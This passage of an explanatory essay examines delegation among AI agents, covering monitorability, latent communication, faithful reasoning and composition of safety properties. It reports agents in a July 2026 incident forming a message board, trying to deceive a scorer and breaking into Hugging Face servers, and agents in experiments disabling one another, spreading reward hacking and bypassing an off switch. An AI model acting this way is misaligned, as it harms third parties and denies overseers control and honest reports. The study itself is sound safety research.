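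Rossi and colleagues tested the method, CacheBack, on questions that combine facts from several sources, such as the height of the highest point in each of the five largest US states. Three agents read different Wikipedia pages, at least 40,000 tokens each, and a fourth answered from what they sent. With the 8-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen 3, accuracy rose from 40.7% with text messages to 55.3% with CacheBack, and the median completion time fell from 612 to 192 seconds. The test had only 50 questions, and the largest model in these comparisons with text had 14 billion weights, so the exact gains may not carry over to bigger systems. But accuracy also rose by 7 to 21 points in the three other model families they tried.

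CacheBack does leave a partial record. Each position that comes from a source document corresponds to a particular token, so a developer could list which passages a subagent selected. In one respect this list is better than a summary, because the reviewer can see the original wording. But latent steps have no corresponding tokens, so if a subagent's doubts about a placebo went into those steps, the list wouldn't show them.

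Saving all the numbers wouldn't make the record readable. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to help detect tampering with a cache, but an untampered cache is no easier to read. Schmidt Sciences mentions methods for translating a model's internal states into ordinary language, but someone would then have to check the translation.

If a scaffold passes only text, an orchestrator can't drift into latent communication during training, so developers would have to build it in deliberately. They have a reason to, because it improves speed and accuracy. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that latent communication could rapidly make agents' communication much harder to monitor, and asks companies to disclose whether their models use it.

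### Does the text reflect what determined the answer?

Even a complete log in plain English can be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether dividing a question into parts makes the written reasoning more faithful. They tried several ways of prompting one model, which was built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

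One of the questions was whether the bands The Shins and Paramore formed in that order. With ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and then answers. In a second method, it writes subquestions, such as when each band formed, and answers them in turn in the same context. In factored decomposition, the model also writes subquestions, but separate calls answer them without the original question in their context, and a final call combines the answers. This is the closest of the three to an orchestrator with subagents.

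The experiments used 1,200 multiple-choice questions. To test whether the model relied on its written reasoning, Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut the reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and had the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not depended much on those steps. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer. The model never mentioned this hint in its reasoning, so if the hint lowered its accuracy, the reasoning had left out something that affected its answers.

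| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher suggests more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

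Factored decomposition did best on all three measures of faithfulness. The hint test, in which the user proposes a wrong answer, suggests why. When the model worked through subquestions in a single context, it followed the hint more often than with ordinary chain of thought, and more often than when it saw example answers but wrote no reasoning. Factored decomposition seems to have helped because the calls that answered the subquestions never saw the hint. The calls that did an orchestrator's two jobs, choosing the subquestions and combining the answers, did see it, which may be why accuracy still fell by nine points.

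Factored decomposition was more faithful than ordinary chain of thought but about four points less accurate, so a developer who rewards only correct answers would have had no reason to choose it. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then asked them again after getting no useful answer. In another test, in which every example in the prompt had "A" as the correct answer, the three methods did not differ significantly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues couldn't observe the model's real reasoning directly, and they studied only one model.

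Current products don't always keep the separation that seems to have mattered. In OpenAI's multi-agent mode, the root agent decides how much of its conversation to pass to each subagent, and in one example in OpenAI's documentation it passes all of it. If a user begins the drug review with "I'm fairly sure this drug works", every subagent could see that remark. K2.5's subagents work from the roles and assignments the orchestrator writes, so they would see the remark only if the orchestrator repeated it.

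Someone could run the inserted-mistake test on a trained orchestrator by falsifying subagents' reports, but the test is informative only if the false reports remove the majority. In the earlier example with 27 favourable trials out of 40, one false report about five trials can't do that, so an honest orchestrator should give the same verdict. It takes at least two false reports. If the orchestrator still finds a majority in favour after that, its verdict must have come from somewhere other than the reports.

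### Reasoning after heavier training

Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't know how further training would affect the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness, especially training to answer questions by dividing them up. Developers now do that kind of training on a large scale. Rewarding correct answers could teach an orchestrator to rely on good reports, but could equally teach it to ignore reports that add little to the information it already has.

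The Hugging Face attack shows that models with this kind of training can still write down incriminating reasons for their actions. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training its agents to work as subagents was an important reason they deferred to other agents. In their chains of thought, agents justified continuing the attack by saying that their peers were doing it. Baronchelli recounts that investigators found some agents recognised the attack as wrong and outside their assigned task, but joined because helping the group seemed useful.

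This is good evidence that chain of thought can reveal serious misbehaviour, but not that it usually does. Agents that kept their reasons out of the text would be much harder to find. The record also didn't prevent the attack, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring systems for these evaluations.

Anderson expects that adding a model to the training process to penalise bad behaviour would make matters worse. If the behaviour still earns a high reward when it goes unnoticed, agents have a reason to do it more subtly or to hide it from that model. Monitoring the text could therefore make it less faithful.

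### Why delegating in text still helps

Despite these problems, delegation in text still exposes more than doing the same work in a single forward pass, one run through the model's layers that produces one token. If a model could read all 40 papers and produce "yes" as its next token, there would be no intermediate steps for anyone to read. When eight subagents communicate in text, a subagent can tell the orchestrator what it learned about trial 7 only in words.

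Redwood Research recommends measuring "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest chain of computation a system can do without passing through readable text. Delegation in text can keep this depth low even when the total work is enormous, because every message interrupts the hidden computation. Latent communication removes those interruptions. The measure can miss some losses of readability, though. Redwood Research points out that agents could share parts of a KV cache in worrying ways while adding very little depth.

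A single model with a chain of thought also produces readable text, so delegation needs another advantage. I think the most plausible one is that an orchestrator depends on its subagents' reports. A single model can write a careful note about trial 7 and then ignore it, because the paper is still in its context. An orchestrator that never saw the paper has to rely on the report or on what it remembers from training. K2.5's orchestrator can also open papers itself, but the trace shows when it does.

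Delegation also makes it easier to check part of the work. If a reviewer doubts one report, they can give the same five trials and the same assignment to a fresh subagent and compare the answers without repeating the whole review. They need to read the assignment to do this, which is another practical reason not to encrypt it.

### What a complete trace leaves out

Even a perfect trace wouldn't show why the orchestrator divided the work as it did. It might show that the orchestrator gave the six Japanese trials to one subagent and told only that subagent to exclude any trial with an unclear description of the placebo. The orchestrator might have learned that reports on translated papers tend to be unreliable, or this split might have scored slightly better during training for some accidental reason. Or those six trials might be the unfavourable ones, and the orchestrator might already be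 leaning towards a favourable verdict.

The Conductor's plain-language plans have the same gap, because they list the subtasks but not the reasons for choosing them. An orchestrator can add an explanation in its chain of thought, but that explanation might not reflect how it actually chose them.

A hand-written recipe may not contain its reasons either, but we can ask the people who wrote it. Reppert and colleagues could explain why their placebo recipe had two branches, and they could then discover that one branch added almost nothing. We can't ask anyone why a learned split divides the work as it does, because it came from a long series of training attempts in which some ways of dividing the work happened to score above average.

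Subtasks that the orchestrator never assigned are even easier to miss. If it doesn't assign any subagent to check who funded the trials, all eight reports can be accurate and nothing in the log will look like an error. Someone checking the log can notice the gap only if they already know what a good review would include.

We can learn more about the reasons for a split by changing the task and running it again. A reviewer could translate the six Japanese papers into English first, or swap their results with those of six favourable trials, and repeat each version several times to allow for chance. If the strict instruction goes to the papers with unfavourable results, whatever their language, that's much better evidence of a bias than anything the orchestrator writes about its reasons.

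## Whether a bounded subtask yields a bounded agent

A reviewer who can read every assignment in the drug review knows what the orchestrator asked for, but not what the subagents will do. "Read these five trials and report which ones used a placebo" is a narrow request, but the subagent that receives it is usually a general model that could also write software, search the web or send emails. A model answering one of the single-paragraph calls in a recipe could do little beyond the task, while a subagent with tools and a hundred steps can do much more.

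### Four kinds of bound

"Bounded" can describe an agent's assignment, resources, abilities or aims, and a limit on one doesn't imply a limit on the others.

| What has a limit | In the drug review | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The subagent should read five trials and report on placebos | The instruction, if the subagent follows it |
| Resources | The subagent can take 100 steps | The scaffold, which ends the run |
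| Abilities | The subagent can't open other files, or wouldn't know how to break into a database | Tools and permissions, or a lack of skill |
| Aims | The subagent isn't trying to achieve anything beyond an accurate report | Training |

For most subagents, little is limited besides the assignment and resources. Removing permissions, as Claude Code does for its Explore subagent, restricts the actions a subagent can take but doesn't reduce the underlying model's capabilities.

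A typical subagent still meets Drexler's definition of a service, but his reasons for trusting services may not apply to it. The definition covers a system's results, resources and time, but not what the system does while it works. To limit that, Drexler relied on training that narrows a system to its task, which a general model with a narrow instruction hasn't had.

In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three instances of the same Claude model worked on a shared machine, each rewriting the same program in a different programming language. Each assignment was clear and finite, and the agents had four hours. At first, none of them knew about the others. They soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and began to disable each other's accounts, kill each other's programs and disguise their own. An instruction such as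 "Rewrite this program in Rust" specifies what an agent should deliver but doesn't restrict how it does so.

Anthropic ran this 120 times per model. Runs with the newest models usually ended in a truce, including 98% of those with Mythos 5, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. But even the Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating.

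### Fixed search areas and a group that chose its own

Anthropic also compared two ways of dividing a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In one, people assigned each agent a section of code to search independently. In the other, 45 agents were given the same prompt, their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and decided among themselves who would search where. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

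With the model Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. The self-coordinating group found 266 using 27 million, or about ten per million.

But roughly half of the group's findings were outside the core directories where the independent agents had been told to look, and most of its advantage came from choosing better places to search. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token if we count only flaws in the core directories. By rough arithmetic, the group still found about five per million tokens there, even though it spent some of its tokens elsewhere.

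This is a drawback of fixed assignments. Half of what the group found lay outside the search areas people had drawn, so agents confined to those areas would have missed it however diligently they searched. The group's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

Fixed assignments have an advantage too. The group missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. A fixed division ensures that an agent looks in every assigned place, while agents that choose for themselves go where they expect to find the most. In the drug review, a self-coordinating group might discover an important trial that nobody had listed but never review trial 31.

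The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting agents choose where to search, because the self-coordinating agents also had a forum, peer review and a longer run. It also doesn't show that either group was safer, since the self-coordinating agents had permission to search all 15 projects. It does show why developers will want to loosen assignments, because agents that can decide where to look may find much more.

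### Agents that were supposed to work alone

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was an unplanned and much larger test of whether agents stay within narrow assignments. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation with 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with a single task, a limited budget and its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer without open access to the internet).

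Each of these agents was a general model with a narrow instruction, like most subagents, but no orchestrator had assigned its task, so the incident isn't a direct test of delegation. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software packages. One agent concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the service, and left a request for help there. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting. About 1,200 eventually used the service as a message board, and about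 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which agents took control of some of its servers and copied private data.

The agents had little to gain from the attack. They had quickly worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving their tasks. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. So they looked for a way to deceive it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag.

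METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

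Most of these agents still aimed to pass their own tests, but others gave up their tasks for the sake of the group. One wrote in its chain of thought, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail but would give the rest information about the scorer. One especially active agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. An agent with a very large budget also agreed, reasoning that its own chances of passing were already close to zero. Another considered the same kind of experiment but backed out minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its own task was too high.

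Some agents refused to join, and one wrote that the activity on the board was clearly unethical. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined. No agent tried to alert a person, and METR found at most six that considered it.

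METR's investigators acknowledge a weakness in their account. Three people had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule that out. The count of agents on the board is more reliable than the classification of their motives.

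### Did training to delegate cause the communication?

OpenAI trains its models to start subagents and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. Some agents without that tool also came to communicate, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) offers an explanation: "We believe that this behavior started due to generalization from multi-agent training." On this view, the models learned in training that working with other agents helps, and then did so even where nobody had given them a way to.

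The evidence comes from OpenAI's review of old training runs. In May, an agent in training couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and started writing their own. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat during one run that contributed to the research model, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

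This fits OpenAI's explanation, but also a simpler one. The research model was in training while an earlier message board existed. If agents that used the board sometimes got better results, training would have reinforced using it, whether or not the model had ever practised with the official tool. OpenAI accepts that training reinforced the behaviour, but its belief is about how the behaviour began, which the trend during a single run can't show.

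An experiment could settle this by training two copies of a model, one with the collaboration tool and one without, giving both the same impossible tasks, and observing which copy looks for other agents. None of the published reproductions does this. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training and couldn't query the research model because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

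The closest attempt is *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces parts of the incident. When the experimenters added a line to the prompt telling agents that they had been trained to collaborate effectively, the agents contacted others much more often. The paper calls this possible "crude evidence" for the training explanation. It is crude because telling a model about its training is very different from training it, and the added line may itself have made the agents more collaborative.

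Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, isolated a different cause much more cleanly. They gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a place to store notes. Each agent's prompt presented this place as part of its own workspace, but all four shared it. Two of the problems depended on each other. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, another had to do the same for 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums, 34 × 39 = 1,326. Each agent had only one of the numbers, so it needed the other's result to get the answer.

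OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another agent's notes in all 50 runs when the prompt included an ordinary sentence along the lines of "check your workspace again before submitting", and in one run out of 50 without it. No prompt mentioned other agents. A second team member rebuilt the experiment independently and got the same two results. When each agent had a private store instead, no pair reached the right answer.

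So agents can pool their work because of a shared folder and a harmless instruction. The experiment doesn't show that they meant to cooperate. In one case, an agent opened another's note only because both had happened to use the same name for it. The experiment also doesn't test OpenAI's explanation, because the experimenters varied the prompt and the storage but not the models' training.

### Why would an agent give up its own score?

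Training that rewards agents for their own results should discourage them from sacrificing those results. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI trained groups of agents on a shared reward.

Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving their tasks, and every agent's reward is the number of tasks the group solves. The group solves one task on average. If one agent gives up its own task to explore, and what it learns raises the other four agents' chances to 50%, the group solves two on average. Every agent's expected reward doubles, including the exploring agent's. If each agent were rewarded only for its own task, the exploring agent would get nothing. A model trained on shared rewards might keep making such sacrifices in an evaluation that scores each agent separately.

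A reader of the post suggested instead that subagents rewarded for the orchestrator's success may learn to follow instructions they find in their surroundings, without caring about the group. Agents that learned to value the group's reward should sacrifice more when the group benefits more, whereas agents that learned to follow instructions should sacrifice more when another agent tells them to.

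METR's examples are mixed evidence for the two explanations. Recruiters did pressure agents, but some agents volunteered without pressure, and the one that backed out had weighed the benefit to the group against its own risk. Nobody has tested either explanation, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training to show whether the conditions for either were present. The reader pointed out that the instruction-following account wouldn't apply to Kimi K2.5, whose subagents are frozen. If either explanation is right, joint training could make a subagent less likely to stick to its assignment, and freezing the subagent would avoid this.

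### Impossible tasks, cheating and borrowed goals

OpenAI names three other causes, and the evidence is strongest for one of them, impossible tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other. The same models worked on both kinds of task, so a difference in training can't explain the gap. Time may explain part of it, because agents stuck on hard tasks keep going for longer, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were also more likely to use the board.

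This finding counts against Drexler's argument that a system with a small goal has no use for extra resources. Retrieving one flag is about as small as a goal can be. The argument holds only while the system can reach its goal by ordinary means. An agent that can solve its task in an hour gains nothing by breaking into another company's servers. But when the task is impossible, every legitimate option has already failed, and even a very unlikely option can look worth trying unless the agent is penalized for effort and side effects.

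The same problem could arise in the drug review if a subagent had to answer yes or no about a trial whose report doesn't mention a placebo. OpenAI says it is expanding rewards for agents that recognise a broken task and either ask for clarification or stop.

Reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the developer didn't intend, helps to explain why agents looked outside their sandboxes. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model.

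Agents also took on each other's goals. One considered running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but hesitated because its task didn't cover real infrastructure. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation, though it had no reason to think the other agent could give it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment on how bad behaviour can spread in this way. Teams of AI coding agents worked on programming problems that each contained one faulty test. Agents working alone seldom cheated, but after an automated check accepted a single case of cheating, the behaviour spread through the teams. These were standard models, so this kind of influence probably doesn't depend on something specific to OpenAI's research model.

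The causes mostly worked together. An impossible task gave an agent a reason to look for another way, and earlier training had rewarded looking in forbidden places. The board then let one agent's discovery reach hundreds of others. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures how much smaller the attack would have been if any one of them had been missing.

### The hundredfold reduction

OpenAI ran the evaluation without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. There were no classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work, no second model to review risky actions, and none of the instructions that tell its products to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents break into infrastructure outside their ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the same kind of agent ran with the harness and system prompt from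 OpenAI's products. (OpenAI names Codex in one place and ChatGPT in another.)

A hundredfold reduction is impressive, and it is good evidence that July's conditions were much worse than those a customer would normally encounter. But the test measures only break-ins, so agents could still often contact each other, take on each other's goals or drop their assignments, even if break-ins became rare.

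The number of agents also matters. If 5% of 20,000 agents would break into something under the weaker setup, that is 1,000 agents, and a hundredfold reduction still leaves ten. That is a large improvement if the agents work separately, but ten may be enough if they share a message board, because each can pass on what it finds. In July, a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others.

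The reduction also comes from text and code around the model, not from a change in its weights. In the research on shared storage, one clause accounted for almost all the difference, which shows how sensitive agents can be to such text. A developer can use that sensitivity to keep agents within bounds, but messages from other agents are also text, and "GO" was enough to overcome one agent's doubts. OpenAI's published result doesn't show whether the production instructions still work after an agent has read a few hundred messages urging it to ignore them.

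### Which bounds held

The agents did not keep to their assignments. In ExploitGym, they had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and they discussed this rule at length. Many treated it as an obstacle to get around and put great effort into making it look as if they had followed it.

The resource limits constrained individual agents but not the group. The agent that started the board spent its last hours sending detailed notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others, so the work outlasted the budget that was supposed to limit it. Drexler expected bounded resources to keep a service's ambitions small, but that depends on one service being unable to hand its project to the next.

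Early on July 12, a large share of the runs, including those of the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, but not because the agents had finished. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but suspects that something external shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

It's harder to say whether the agents' aims were bounded. Those that walked away seem to have had limits that the board couldn't change, and the veto on emailing a stranger shows that even agents taking part in an attack could keep some limits. Many of the rest had a narrow aim but no limit on how to achieve it. Others adopted new aims within hours. A developer could not have predicted from their assignments alone which agents would do which of these.

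OpenAI had left the agents' skills unrestricted because it wanted to measure them. It restricted their access, but the agents were skilled at getting past restrictions and got past these. Limits on access can work when agents have no route around them. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, agents with private storage never obtained each other's results. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduces the first step of the July incident with agents that can't finish their task, and finds that they ask for help on a channel nobody assigned to them. A rule against using shared services didn't prevent this, and the paper recommends keeping such services out of the sandbox.

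In the drug review, the safest subagent would therefore receive the text of its five trials and have no internet access, no shared folder and no tools except one for returning its report. It could still misread a trial or slant its account, but it couldn't join anything. It also couldn't fetch a missing appendix or notice that a sixth trial existed. Anthropic's search for software flaws gives some idea of what developers might lose by accepting these limits.

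## Whether safe parts make a safe system

Even if a developer accepts those limits and every subagent in the drug review does its job properly, the combined report can still mislead. Suppose each of eight subagents reads five trials and is told to report the main result and any side effect that is clearly more common among patients who took the drug. Each finds one case of liver failure in a drug group and none in the placebo groups. One case could easily be chance, so each subagent rightly leaves it out. The orchestrator receives eight reports that mention no serious side effects, and summarises them accurately. But the 40 trials contain eight cases of liver failure, all among patients on the drug. If the drug were harmless and the groups were equally large, the probability of that would be one in 256.

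A property composes if a system has it whenever every part has it. In the drug review, lack of internet access composes, because if neither the orchestrator nor any subagent can reach the internet, the review can't either. Accuracy doesn't compose, because eight accurate reports can be combined into a misleading one.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses the same definition and proves that safety doesn't compose by constructing pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe as a system. So no guarantee can cover all agents, but the proof doesn't show how often ordinary teams of agents go wrong.

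### Teams that behave worse than their members

The most detailed experiment is in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, a group based largely at Anthropic. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. In every task, the most profitable solution harms people.

Ten of the tasks involve a consultancy that writes a proposal for a client. Each task is based on conduct that a US federal agency took action against, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The agents have roles such as research director or cost analyst and exchange emails, and one of them writes the final proposal. In the other two tasks, a project manager divides a programming job among several coders. One team builds a news recommender for a site where false stories attract more views. The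 other writes a policy for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment costs eight times as much as sending the patient home.

Seven AI models from different companies graded the proposals. They used criteria from consulting competitions to grade usefulness and eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave, to grade ethics. For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues instead ran each program on new data and measured either views and the share of misinformation or cost and missed cases of sepsis, depending on the task. They converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

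The table shows how far the teams' average scores were above or below those of single agents.

| Tasks | Usefulness, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Usefulness, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis policy | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams were more useful and less ethical than single agents in all three settings. The gap was especially large when a bank asked how to earn more from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that single agents scored 0.1 for usefulness and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while teams scored 0.8 and 0.35. A single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. A team proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes, steering them into repeated refinancing,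 and preparing paperwork to satisfy regulators.

Single agents refuse more often, and refusals get very high ethics scores, but this explains only part of the gap in the consultancy tasks. When Shen and colleagues removed refusals, the gap fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. They also had people rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals scored 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' scored 0.72. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how much raters would have disagreed.

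### How the concern for ethics got lost

Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns by email, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, mostly ignored these emails and sometimes stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. A team could therefore produce a proposal that several of its members had objected to.

The news recommender shows how this can happen without any argument. According to the team's documentation in one run, the system should minimise misinformation, but a different agent wrote the ranking code, which placed articles higher the more likely they were to be false. As a result, 88% of the top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent on the same task. This looks more like a mix-up than a decision to put profit first, since the same ranking would make sense in a tool that shows moderators the worst articles first. It's still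 a safety failure, and someone who read only the documentation would have missed it.

Rearranging the consultancy teams made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 teams of three to 16 agents, with different hierarchies, roles and email connections. Only the share of agents with prompts telling them to ignore ethics clearly mattered. In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, a single agent scored roughly 0.95 for ethics, while teams of two, four and eight agents all scored about 0.75 to 0.85.

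The choice of model mattered much more. With Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the recommender task, single agents and teams both became more ethical, but the gap stayed the same. So better training of individual models can nearly close the gap in some settings without narrowing it in others. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed because the agents couldn't format their emails correctly.

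All of these are older models, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested six frontier models in a structure where one agent directs others. Models that refused harmful requests when working alone didn't reliably refuse them in this structure, and some of the failures led to malicious tool calls.

### Prompted teams and trained orchestrators

Shen and colleagues assigned the roles through prompts and didn't train the teams to work together. In the consultancy, people also chose the roles. In the software tasks, a model acting as project manager decided how to split the work, so those results show that a model's own decomposition can lose a constraint, but not whether training a model to delegate makes this more or less likely.

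The effect of end-to-end training depends on the reward. If a developer rewards only views, training will favour divisions of work that lose track of misinformation, because those get more views. If the reward also penalises misinformation in the finished recommender, training will discourage those divisions. End-to-end training has an advantage here because it scores the whole system, where the failure occurs. But the developer has to know what to penalise. For example, a developer who rewards the drug review only for correct verdicts on whether the drug works won't teach it to add up cases of liver failure.

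*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports a follow-up experiment suggesting that organisation can help after all. It attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own job and none looks after the safety of the whole. In the most reliable remedy, a coordinator wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and one agent was responsible for making sure the team met those requirements. With both measures in place, teams behaved roughly like a single agent.

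In the drug review, a safety lead would need to see every side effect from all 40 trials, including those that each subagent had reason to leave out, and would need the authority to reopen the review. Giving one worker such a broad view is sensible, but it gives up part of the original idea of factored cognition, which was supposed to make work safe by keeping each worker's view narrow.

### Agents that would each accept an off switch

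Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people oversee, change or shut it down. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that a system can lack this property too, even when every agent in it is corrigible.

The analysis starts with a game with one agent, which can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. Switching off is worth 0. Acting is worth some amount that the person knows but the agent is unsure about. Waiting is useful because the person will probably block a harmful action. But the person sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough in its action expects to do better by acting at once. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching off.

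Agrawal and colleagues call an agent in a group individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. They call the group corrigible if it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to wait, and if there is no Nash equilibrium in which some agent would do worse by waiting.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if run alone and the other campaign to be worth −0.48 if run alone. These estimates are highly uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The manager knows the true values and is more likely to choose a better option, but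 doesn't always do so.

When the other campaign is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so both are individually corrigible, but only narrowly. The next table shows what they expect when neither campaign is off, with agent 1's value first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

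If both wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. After that, neither gains by going back to waiting, so both bypass the manager. By launching, an agent rules out the possibility that the manager will run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

The example depends on the agents disagreeing about the campaigns and on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always picked the best option, waiting would never be worse than launching. The agents in the example also choose at the same moment, can't communicate, and know each other's fixed beliefs. If real agents could communicate, they might agree to wait, or they might mislead each other.

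Corrigibility composes for any number of agents if the values of their actions add up, but a small departure from additivity can break it. With the same uncertainty and the same manager, an agent will wait if it expects its action to add no more than 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.4 would wait. If running both campaigns brings an extra benefit of 0.15, that agent expects to add 0.55 when the other campaign is running, and it launches.

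This result is about idealised agents and doesn't establish how often language models would behave this way. But it shows that developers can't determine how a group of agents will respond to an off switch by testing each agent separately. Subtasks in a delegated project usually depend on each other, so developers shouldn't assume that the project's value is the sum of the subtasks' values.

People can also make composition fail on purpose by dividing harmful work into parts that each look harmless, as Anderson points out.

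### Five reviewers, one blind spot

Drexler hoped that people could rely on systems they didn't fully trust by having different systems check each other, because collusion would be difficult. But even without collusion, these checks are of little use if the systems all miss the same problems.

Suppose five reviewers check the subagents' reports, and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given error is 0.1^5, or 0.001%. If they all miss the same errors, the chance is 10%, and four of the five reviewers add nothing. In the table's intermediate case, 5% of errors are invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses some of the rest.

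| Number of reviewers | Errors that all miss, if independent | If 5% of errors are invisible to all | If they fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

When reviewers share a blind spot, adding a second reviewer helps, but adding three more makes little difference. The size of the blind spot therefore matters much more than the number of reviewers.

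### How often models make the same mistakes

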